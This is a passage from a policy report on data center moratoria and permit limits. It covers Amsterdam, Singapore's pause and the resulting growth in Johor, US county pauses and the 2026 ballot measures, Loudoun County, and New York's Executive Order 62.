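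National figures show a slowdown. The gross floor space of Dutch data centers, about 71% of which is in the Amsterdam region, grew by 14% in 2020, 10% in 2021, 7% in 2022 and 4% in 2023. But local grid shortages, the national hyperscale ban and the Zeewolde dispute all fell within the same period. The property firm CBRE found that Amsterdam added 62 MW in 2023, less than Frankfurt, London, Paris or Dublin. Dublin added more than Amsterdam even though few new data centers could get a grid connection there at the time, so new capacity in a given year may depend more on old permits and contracts than on current policy.

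Later figures have the same problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped*, the Dutch bank ING reported that about 200 MW of new capacity was under construction but a further 200 MW looked increasingly unlikely. The article attributes this to grid congestion, limited space and public concern about energy use, but does not estimate how much each contributes. A comparison with Haarlemmermeer could help, because it depends on the same full provincial grid but is outside Amsterdam's 2023 freeze and the ban that followed. If data centers have grown just as slowly there, the ban has probably had little effect so far.

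Any effect on the total amount of computing is even less certain. ING noted that Dutch data center work could technically run abroad, for example in Scandinavia, where cooling takes less energy. Amsterdam's grid planners explicitly left displacement out of their study.

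## Singapore: the pause of 2019 to 2022 and the building boom in Johor

Singapore approved no new data centers from 2019 to 2022 and has rationed new capacity since. Meanwhile Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometer causeway, went from almost no data centers to one of the fastest-growing markets in the world. The figures for the two places are good enough to estimate roughly how much building the pause displaced.

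### A pause without a published rule

Singapore's government began the pause without passing a law or announcing it publicly. According to DCD's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), companies learned of the pause when they could no longer obtain permits. Officials first acknowledged it in late 2020, in a short joint statement to The Business Times, a local newspaper. In February 2021 a member of parliament was still asking whether there was a moratorium. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) confirmed a "temporary pause on the release of State land" for data centers, and said the pause also covered new data centers on existing State land. The ministry added that it had told the industry in 2019.

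The government did not need a law to pause new data centers because it controlled the industrial land where companies wanted to build, and it could stop granting leases without publishing a rule. The Dutch state blocked Meta's Zeewolde campus in the same way, but Singapore did it for a whole country. The method is quick, but it left developers with no written rule to read, no end date to plan around and probably no formal decision to challenge.

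The ministry's main reason was the speed of growth. Over the previous five years it had approved 14 data centers on State land with 768 MW of computing capacity, up from 12 with 307 MW in the five years before. It also cited data centers' heavy use of water and electricity. When the government reopened applications, its economic development agency, EDB (2022), also cited their use of land and Singapore's obligations under the Paris climate agreement. By 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

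Data centers used 5.3% of Singapore's electricity in 2019, when the pause began, and about 7%, or 3.40 terawatt-hours, in 2020, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2021). Accounts of the pause often cite the 7% figure, although it dates from after the pause began. Singapore acted early, at a lower share than Ireland, where data centers had reached 14% of electricity use by the year the regulator restricted connections.

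Projects approved before the pause probably kept adding capacity, as they did in Dublin and Amsterdam. The official total rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to 1,400 MW by May 2024, before any of the capacity awarded after the pause could have opened. Part of this increase may come from a change in how officials count capacity, since the consultancy DC Byte found only 1,072 MW in operation in January 2025.

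### Reopening by competition

Since 2022, Singapore has held two competitions in which companies bid for a fixed amount of capacity, rather than going back to approving projects as they came in.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity offered | 60 MW | At least 200 MW |
| Capacity provisionally awarded | About 80 MW (July 2023) | 200 MW (August 2026) |
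| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
| Maximum PUE | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan to cut or offset emissions | At least 50% of power from approved sources |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site with 100 MW of computers needs 130 MW in total at a PUE of 1.3, and 125 MW at 1.25. Both calls also required the top level of Singapore's green building certificate for data centers. Computer Weekly reported that pilot winners would get 30-year leases instead of the 20 years previously proposed, so the government was still using land to influence data center development.

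More than 20 companies or groups submitted proposals to the pilot. One of the winners, DayOne (formerly the international arm of GDS), planned to open the first phase of its 20 MW site in 2026, three years after the award, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.

In May 2024 the government published a roadmap promising at least 300 MW of additional capacity "in the next few years", plus 200 MW for operators that use green energy, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The second call followed 18 months later. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) lists the energy sources that count toward its 50% requirement, which include biomethane, low-carbon ammonia, hydrogen and on-site solar. The call again drew more than 20 proposals. EDB's *Four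 Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) reports that the four winners received 50 MW each, all on Jurong Island, an industrial area where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data center park. The government will consider whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months.

Singapore chose the projects it thought most useful, whereas Amsterdam's exemptions favored whoever had applied first. Although Singapore's pause began over land, power and climate targets, officials gave AI projects preference for the little capacity they released. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) praised the pilot winners for bringing AI computing to Singapore, and the second call aimed to strengthen the country's standing as a "trusted hub" for AI.

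The two calls have awarded about 280 MW in the seven years since the pause began, or 40 MW a year, compared with at least 154 MW a year before it. A bill proposed in 2026 would put some of the rules into law by requiring a license for any data center with a critical load of 3 MW or more, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*.

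### What developers have built in Johor

Many reports on Johor quote a single large number that combines working data centers with ones that may never be built. DC Byte counts them separately. "Live" capacity is in operation. "Committed" projects have secured land, power and everything else they need but have not started construction. "Early stage" projects have secured only some of what they need.

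| Date | Live | Under construction | Committed or early stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | – | – | – | About 16 MW |
| Early 2024 | – | – | Most of the total, with construction | Nearly 1,600 MW |
| January 2025 | 397 MW | 206 MW | About 3,200 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| July 2025 | 487 MW | 324 MW | About 4,800 MW | About 5,600 MW |
| July 2026 | About 875 MW | – | – | 7,000 MW |

The first two rows come from DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor*, which found that total supply had grown a hundredfold in five years. The January 2025 figures are calculated from the changes DCD reports between January and July. The last row comes from AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), which cites an estimate by the property consultancy JLL. JLL estimated that planned projects would raise capacity eightfold to 7,000 MW. It may count capacity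 differently from DC Byte, so the rise in live capacity since July 2025 is approximate.

Less than a tenth of Johor's total capacity was in operation in July 2025. Operators also use less power than they reserve. The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reports that 11 Johor projects had a combined capacity of 2,248 MW at the end of 2024, while 19 data centers across Malaysia were using 434.5 MW.

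National totals are an even less reliable guide to construction. In October 2026 Malaysia's parliament heard that data centers had approval for 12.3 GW of electricity supply but would need at most 8.39 GW by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Two weeks later a minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23.5 GW, including approved projects not yet running.

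### Who uses the capacity, and how much of it is for AI

Johor's data center operators mostly rent their facilities to other companies. In early 2024, Bridge Data Centres had 69% of live capacity and GDS had 23%. The customers and investors behind the growth include Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, uses DayOne's sites in Malaysia through DayOne's partnership with Oracle.

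None of the capacity counts separate AI from other computing. DCD reports that many Johor sites are designed specifically for AI and that most offer more than 100 MW, while most of those around Kuala Lumpur offer less than 20 MW. But Johor also hosts ordinary cloud services, including those for social media and online shopping. AI's share is probably larger among planned sites than among those already running, since most of the plans date from after the AI boom began.

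Some of the AI work is for Chinese companies that US export rules bar from importing the best chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center. DCD mentions a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that engineers from Chinese AI companies flew suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models there. An industry source in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) suggests that operators may have reserved for Chinese clients half of the electricity they contracted for future AI demand. This is one anonymous estimate, but it fits the other reports.

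### How much of the growth came from the pause

AsiaOne calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium and puts the benefit at $35 billion. DC Byte (2024) also links the rapid growth in Johor, and in nearby Batam in Indonesia, to the pause. The early timing fits, since Johor had almost no data centers before 2019 and most of its early growth came between 2021 and 2023.

But Johor grew fastest after Singapore had reopened. In the first half of 2025 alone, developers added about 1.6 GW of committed and early-stage projects, as much as Johor's entire supply at the start of 2024. By then several other things had changed:

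- ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and demand for AI computing soared.
- Malaysia introduced tax breaks for data centers in 2022.
- In August 2023 the national electricity company, TNB, opened a fast track that aimed to connect data centers in 12 months instead of 36 to 48.

Johor also has about 26 times as much land as Singapore, with cheaper water and power. These advantages predate 2019, so they cannot explain the timing of the boom on their own, but they help explain why developers stayed. DCD reports that much of the initial overflow from Singapore went to the area around Kuala Lumpur before the center of the market shifted south to Johor.

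A rough calculation can show how much the pause might explain. Suppose Singapore had kept approving 154 MW a year for the six years to mid-2025. Subtracting the 80 MW it did award gives

154 MW × 6 years − 80 MW = about 840 MW of missing capacity.

The average of 154 MW a year is probably too low, because it covers the five years to early 2021 and the pause began in 2019. If all 768 MW were added in the three years from 2016 to 2018, the pace was 256 MW a year and the missing capacity is about 1,460 MW.

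Johor had 811 MW live or under construction in July 2025. The pause could therefore account for all of that capacity, but for only 15 to 26% of the 5,600 MW total. This assumes that every missing project went to Johor, although some went to Kuala Lumpur or Batam. On the other hand, Singapore might have approved far more than before once AI demand surged, if it had found the land and power. The pause probably started Johor's growth, and cheap resources, government help and AI demand made it so large.

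Industry predictions also support a bigger role for AI. Chow, Lai and Liu (2023), in *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore*, interviewed 31 people in the industry. Some expected that sensitive or time-critical work, including finance and AI, would stay in Singapore, while storage, video streaming and social media would move to cheaper places. But Johor attracted large sites designed for AI. The interviewees may have been thinking of inference rather than training.

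Singapore's government also encouraged companies to use both Singapore and Johor. It praised the pilot winners for linking their new sites with data centers abroad, and in January 2025 Singapore and Malaysia created a special economic zone with tax incentives for data centers. Displacement eased the strain on Singapore's land and grid, but the pause did little to limit computing and may even have led companies to build bigger sites than Singapore would have allowed. Companies built in Johor despite obstacles that Chow and colleagues' interviewees described, such as unfamiliar laws, corruption and a shortage of skilled workers. A developer moving between US counties would not face most of these obstacles.

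### Johor's own limits

In June 2024, Johor set up a committee to vet data center projects. The state says the committee rejected 30% of applications for failing sustainability or infrastructure standards. In November 2025, Johor stopped approving what it calls Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers. Johor officials use these tiers to describe water use, while the rest of the industry uses tiers to rate a site's reliability. According to w.media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025), officials said Tier 1 and 2 sites use 200 times as much water as Tier 3 and 4 sites, which typically use 200,000 liters a day.

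That implies 40 million liters a day for a banned site, and few developers seem to want that much. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia cites figures from Malaysia's water regulator for Johor and two other states, where 101 applications came to 808 million liters a day, an average of 8 million each. A separate halt on water-cooled data centers until 2027 covers only sites that run evaporative cooling around the clock on the public water supply, according to w.media's *Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'*. Developers can still use treated wastewater or dry cooling.

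Johor's decisions on individual water requests probably matter more than the ban. In November 2026 the chief minister said the state had approved 21 million liters a day for 19 data centers that had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The approved amount is about 1% of the state's treated water. Local shortages are still possible. AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027* reports that officials see the main problem as distributing water to where people need it.

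Johor has no comparable cap on power, but new projects must show where their electricity will come from, and approval increasingly depends on renewable energy. DCD found no large-scale public opposition in October 2025, but within months residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data center complex.

### Where projects may go next

A property analyst told AsiaOne in July 2026 that tighter scrutiny in Malaysia might send investment elsewhere, and that Thailand was already getting more inquiries. Pinsent Masons then reported that Thai authorities had temporarily stopped approving and building many data centers while they wrote national standards for power, water and environmental impact. Developers can still look to other countries, but resource limits on data centers have now spread from Singapore to Malaysia and Thailand.

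Johor faced a different kind of restriction in November 2026, when the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through Southeast Asia. It also blacklisted seven related companies in the region, including Speedmatrix. According to The Star's *Is Malaysia's data centre boom already over?* (2026), Nvidia had reportedly suspended server shipments to Malaysia and three neighboring countries. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but a property consultant in Johor said investors had become more selective and had not left. Developers can get around a water shortage by changing the cooling system or building across a border, but moving to Thailand would not help a company that cannot get the chips there either.

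## United States towns and counties: zoning pauses and the 2026 ballot measures

In the United States, most restrictions on data centers come from towns and counties, which control zoning and many permits. In November 2026, voters decided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two weeks later, Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, adopted a pause. A developer may be able to avoid a local moratorium by building in the next county, so moratoria greatly limit construction only if many places adopt them and keep them for a long time.

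### Montgomery County: from executive order to law

Many local moratoria start with a dispute over one site. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a developer wanted to turn a vacant Social Security building into a 42-acre, 150 MW data center. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports that the plan caused an uproar, partly because the area is majority-minority and already has more than its share of environmental harm. County lawmakers, who had supported a data center bill in 2024, backed away from it. The district's councilman said lawmakers had not understood what such a site would mean for infrastructure, water and power. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a guide to Virginia and Maryland by the law firm Venable, reports that the county has since adopted a pause.

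Neighboring Montgomery County, a suburb of Washington, D.C., paused data center applications in June 2026 and passed a full moratorium law in July. The dispute was over a data center proposed for the site of a closed power plant in Dickerson. The county executive, Marc Elrich, imposed the June pause by ordering the permitting department to stop accepting, processing or considering applications for new data centers for six months. The MoCo Show, a local news site, reports that the order covered every proposed project, including Dickerson, and could end early if the county council adopted permanent zoning rules.

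The council then passed a law setting a longer pause of 18 months. That length was a compromise between members' proposals for six months and two years, according to the Washington Examiner's *DMV counties push for pause on data center construction*. A committee had backed the 18-month version a week before the full council passed it.

MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months* describes two council votes on the same day. The council first passed a zoning amendment, ZTA 26-01, which defines "data center". Without a clear definition, a developer could avoid the pause by calling its project something else. The council then passed the moratorium, Expedited Bill 19-26, by 11 votes to 0. It stops new permits until early 2028 but does not affect existing data centers. During the pause, the county will study water and power use and write long-term rules, alongside a state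 review.

The Banner expects the law to be harder for developers to challenge than the executive order it replaced. Councilmember Will Jawando said the issues to settle were noise, water use and tax rates. These are ordinary local concerns, but some residents at the vote held signs calling for a ban on AI data centers in particular.

### What the pauses cover and how long they last

Different parts of local government have suggested pauses. In Dubuque County, Iowa, the zoning commission suggested one. KDST's *Dubuque County Supervisors Approve Moratorium on Data Center Development* reports that the county's three supervisors started with a four-month draft and voted 2–1 for a full year. In Howard County, Maryland, a council member proposed a pause because the county's zoning rules for data centers dated from 1993. The Banner reports that the council could not change the zoning code until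 after the November election, so the pause also gave the next council time to act.

The mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 6 November 2026, and the city council approved it four days later, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Boise had no applications for such sites. The mayor said they "don't belong anywhere in Idaho" and that she was acting because the state had not, so her aim went beyond the city's own land and water.

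Some moratoria apply only to data centers above a certain size. Champaign County, Illinois, stopped permits for data centers with more than 10,000 square feet of processing space, according to Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers*. The industry definition of hyperscale that the Congressional Research Service cites uses the same floor area but also requires at least 100 MW. Without a power minimum, the county's moratorium could cover a building far too small to train a frontier model.

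Edmond, Oklahoma, has a broader pause. The city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center. Existing sites therefore cannot grow if they need a new permit, whereas exemptions let sites in Dublin and Amsterdam keep adding capacity. On 9 November Edmond's council voted 5–0 to extend the pause to 30 June 2027, saying it needed more time to assess possible rules.

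The shortest pause in the table below comes from *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local moratoria across the country. The Charlotte example comes from Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), and the longest pause comes from *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development* (Azha, 2026).

| Place | Length | What it stops | Source |
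|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days | Data center development | Bommarito |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | New data centers, but not existing projects | Route Fifty |
| Champaign County, Illinois | 12 months | Permits for large data centers outside incorporated towns | Mahomet Daily |
| Dubuque County, Iowa | 12 months | Applications and approvals for any data center | KDST |
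| Howard County, Maryland | To 2 November 2027 | New data centers | The Banner |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 18 months | Permits for new data centers | MyMCMedia |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | Two years | Data center development | Azha |

Large data centers can wait years for a grid connection, so a 100-day pause may not delay a project if the developer can keep working on its power supply in the meantime. A two-year pause is more serious for AI companies because the largest AI sites can go from empty land to operation in less time.

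### Why the counts range from 54 to 632

Nobody has a complete list of local moratoria. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 in July 2026, and the National League of Cities, which represents local governments, counted 76 in August. The Information, a technology news site, counted more than 500, and a commercial vendor counted 632.

The totals differ partly because the trackers use different criteria. The League counts 76 local governments that at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, including those that failed, such as Cheyenne, Wyoming. Even with this broad definition, Route Fifty warns that the list is far from exhaustive. A separate Georgia Tech tracker lists almost 40 local governments with moratoria in Georgia alone, more than half of the League's national total.

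Bommarito, a legal researcher affiliated with Stanford, tried to count the moratoria more systematically. He built an archive of about 4,400 original documents and checked his list against 709 primary sources on moratoria. By April 2026 he had found at least 222 moratoria in 30 states.

That total covers solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage as well as data centers. More than half of the moratoria, so at least 112, are on data centers. Michigan had 34 data center moratoria and Georgia had 24. Battery storage moratoria spread after a fire at a large battery site in California in January 2025, and Bommarito thinks he missed many of them. The categories also overlap, because some county boards in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado paused several of these technologies in a single measure.

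The minimum of 112 in April is already well above the counts of 54 and 76 from that summer, so those two trackers must have missed many places. The higher counts are plausible if moratoria kept spreading. Of the 213 measures for which Bommarito has dates, 24 came before 2025, 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. That is about 32 a month. At the same pace through November, the total would reach

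222 + (7 × 32) = about 446 moratoria of all kinds.

A tracker's count for data centers alone would exceed 500 only if the count grew faster or the tracker used a wider definition, such as one that includes proposals, extensions and pauses that have ended.

Bommarito also examined 348 moratorium texts to see how well local governments write them. About 59% did not define the use they were stopping, and 77% contained no exemptions. Only about one in five included the detailed findings that courts expect on why the pause was necessary. These figures cover all the technologies together, so the shares for data centers may differ.

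The lack of exemptions is surprising, given how much exempted projects have mattered in other countries. Without exemptions, a developer with a project under way has to claim vested rights in court, and a small town may not want to pay to defend the case. Bommarito advises local officials to exempt existing sites, approved projects and nearly complete applications.

The number of moratoria doesn't measure how much building they prevent. Boise's and Montgomery County's each count as one, but only Montgomery County had a project to stop.

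### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters limited or opposed data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot that day, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that favored them.

| What voters decided | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
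| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules for areas outside towns | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved a requirement for a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Approved financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
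| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezoning for a data center | 4 | Ohio |
| Rejected data centers as a permitted use of an area | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

The exception, in the last row, is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers.

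The measures varied a lot. Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Most data centers will reach the power limit first. Han and colleagues estimate that a site with 20 MW of computers and evaporative cooling would generally need 100,000 to 500,000 gallons on its peak day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve any development that costs more than $450 million on one particular site. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected the rezoning of four pieces of land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents had forced that vote by filing 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 required, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

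The known margins were wide. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters across the November measures rejected data center development. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had earlier voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66% to 34%) to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts.

Mahoney also writes that, outside Harwood, voters either banned data centers or halted all planned ones, which overstates the results. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and others only added a step, such as a public vote or a financial guarantee. Only 17 of the 41 measures created a full or partial ban, and some of the partial bans apply only to large data centers.

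The results are also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, four of them in Wilmington. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped communities in the state draft their ballot language. Virginia and Texas, which have some of the country's largest data center markets, had no measures.

Forty out of 41 is a striking result, but the places that voted were not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and people are most likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered them. Some attempts never reached the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters there could not overturn a tax break for a data center. The results are good evidence that voters will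 restrict data centers when they get to vote on it, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a county where nobody has organized, although a national poll points in the same direction.

By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026, and 46 went against data centers. Bonatesta lists three more for December (two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota), which would bring the year's total to 50.

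### Loudoun County pauses new applications

Loudoun County has 245 data centers in operation or under construction. In its 2027 budget, the county expects $1.3 billion from them, or 40% of its revenue, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a DCD report.

For 25 years Loudoun County treated data centers much like office buildings. Developers could build them "by right", meaning that staff approved any project that met the zoning rules, without a vote by elected officials. In March 2025 the Board of Supervisors voted 7–2 to end this. New data centers now need a special exception, which requires public hearings and a board vote (McGuireWoods, *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, 2025). The board exempted certain projects whose developers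 had applied before 12 February 2025.

That change was the first phase of a longer rewrite. The second phase covers where data centers may go, substations, on-site power, batteries, noise and building heights, and the county expects to finish it in 2027, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. On 22 July 2026 the board voted 6–1 to have staff study a pause that would last until the new rules were ready, and asked them to report back on 15 September.

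According to Venable, County Attorney Leo Rogers told the board that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state gives them. In 1975 the state's supreme court struck down a freeze on development applications in neighboring Fairfax County for this reason. In April 2026 Bommarito listed Virginia as one of two states that prohibit local moratoria altogether, and noted that Loudoun had publicly concluded it could not adopt one.

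The board adopted a pause anyway, on 17 November 2026, by seven votes to one with one abstention. The pause is retroactive to 15 September 2026 and ends in September 2027. Reports of its length differ because Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, appears to count from the vote, while Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, appears to count from the earlier date. Backdating stops developers from avoiding the pause by applying while the board was still debating, much as a preparatory decision does in the Netherlands.

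The pause leaves a great deal untouched:

- The 245 data centers that are running or under construction can continue.
- Projects exempted in 2025 can still use the easier by-right process. ServerNews notes that the county could remove this exemption later.
- The county had 33 pending applications, and accounts differ on what happens to them. ServerNews describes a stop on new applications, while Cornfield describes a delay in approvals, which would affect pending ones too.

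Of those 33 applications, 20 include a data center and the other 13 are for substations alone. Even if the county froze all of them, the 20 data center applications would equal about 8% of the 245 data centers it has. Newer data centers tend to be larger, so their share of power could be higher.

Loudoun's pause on substations could matter more than its pause on data centers. An exempted data center still needs power, and it may have to wait if it depends on a substation the county has not approved. The pause would then work partly like a refused grid connection, although the county has no authority over the grid.

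The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned the board that the change would bring lawsuits and disrupt investment plans. A court challenge would probably have a good chance, given what the county's lawyer told the board. But developers have to work with these officials for years, and county opposition can stop a project without a moratorium. In late October, before the vote, Amazon dropped plans for a large data center in Loudoun because county officials opposed it.

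Other Virginia counties have taken a less legally risky approach. In September 2026, neighboring Prince William County voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, as Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. Developers can still apply, but the board can now refuse applications one by one, so a board that wants to stop growth can do so without adopting a moratorium.

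### What comes after a pause

Most pauses are supposed to end with new zoning rules. By August 2026, the National League of Cities had found at least 28 cities and counties with other kinds of data center ordinances, including zoning changes. It had found only three with permanent bans: Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri.

Writing the rules often takes longer than officials expect. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August 2026. In November its council debated the proposed rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Memphis adopted a pause of only 135 days after a vote on an 18-month pause tied. Bommarito advises governments to start drafting permanent rules by the midpoint of a pause, because courts will ask what they did with the time.

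Opponents may also attack the new rules as too weak. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned for a referendum to overturn an ordinance regulating data centers. The city council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it rather than wait for the referendum. The mayor said a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months and left the council unable to act, while a repeal would let it pass a new one at its next meeting.

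Some cities approve data centers in exchange for benefits. The League lists Festus and St. Louis in Missouri, Joliet in Illinois, and Memphis as having comprehensive agreements with developers. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one project, along with targets for hiring, wages and transparency. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes singling out data centers in energy policy, but told Route Fifty that local communities are best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of a project. Such agreements fit that view, and they can ease local objections without reducing the amount of computing.

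Councils have mostly chosen pauses, and permanent bans were rare until voters got involved. The League had found three permanent bans nationwide by August, while voters approved five full bans and 12 partial ones in one day. Where voters have approved a ban, a council that later wants a data center may need their approval to lift the ban.

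## New York and Texas: statewide pauses on permits and grid connections

A developer blocked by a county moratorium can often build in the next county, but a statewide pause removes that option within the state. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas each ordered one without waiting for a new law. New York is holding up environmental permits for large data centers while officials study their effects. Texas stopped grid connections so officials could check which of a huge number of proposed projects were serious. A pause in Texas could delay far more frontier AI construction than one in New York.

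### New York's Executive Order 62

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order directs the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for building or expanding data centers that can use at least 50 MW, according to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. During the pause, which can last up to a year, the state's utility department will write a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Agencies will then use it to evaluate individual projects.

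The order leaves out several groups:

- applications that the agency had accepted as complete by 14 July
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care
- permits that developers need from local governments

The Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) therefore overstates the pause when it reports that no large data centers can be built in the state for up to a year. A developer that already has its state permits can keep building. But the exemption for local permits may have less effect than it seems, because New York towns generally have to complete an environmental review before they approve a large project, and Beveridge & Diamond read the order as temporarily barring reviews of individual data centers.

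The research exemption could matter for AI because leading developers use more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A university computing center would presumably qualify, but a commercial AI company would find it harder to, especially if it also used the site to serve customers.

Hochul gave local reasons for the order. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and reports that she also mentioned water supplies and noise. The rest of the order is about the terms on which companies may build. It calls for guidance on how towns can negotiate benefits from developers, a review of the rules on water use, and a working group on grid connections. The state will also consider a fund for grid improvements, paid for by data center applicants.

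### The bill that Hochul did not sign that day

New York's legislature had already passed a moratorium in early June, as bill S10642/A11560. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) describes it as a 12-month freeze on data center permits. It applies to data centers of 20 MW or more, so it would stop a 30 MW data center that the executive order does not cover. The lower threshold matters more for ordinary cloud computing and inference than for frontier training, since the largest AI sites are many times bigger than either threshold.

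Hochul signed an executive order, and Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, reports that she had decided to act on her own. Some reports wrongly say that she signed this bill on 14 July. The mistake is easy to make because the legislature had passed a moratorium weeks before headlines such as Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) appeared.

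The bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on 2 September, when *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it among the more than 750 bills the legislature had passed that session. It is unclear whether she has acted on it since. New York's legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them, so a long wait does not mean a bill has failed.

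Whether she signs the bill would matter even with the order in place, because a governor can withdraw or change an executive order at any time, while only the legislature can repeal a law, usually with the governor's agreement. The pause would also last longer than the one she has ordered if the bill's 12 months ran from the date she signed it.

Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a statewide moratorium. Its legislature passed one in April 2026 for data centers of 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She otherwise thought a moratorium was appropriate, so an exemption like those Dublin and Amsterdam gave to earlier projects might have saved the bill.

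### How much New York had to stop

New York's connection queue held nearly 12 GW of requests, equal to about a third of the highest demand ever recorded on the state's grid. But the state had few large data centers in operation or under construction, so the order mostly affects proposed projects, many of which would probably have failed anyway.

Bisnow estimates that the order halted $10 billion of development. Companies typically spend tens of billions of dollars to build and equip a gigawatt of AI data centers. If the $10 billion includes the computers, it would pay for well under a gigawatt, a small part of the capacity in the queue.

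A one-year pause on permits may delay even a serious project by less than a year, because the order leaves the grid connection queue open and a developer can presumably continue with grid studies while it waits. A project that had already arranged its power and was waiting only for its permit would lose the full year.

### Why Texas wanted to check its queue

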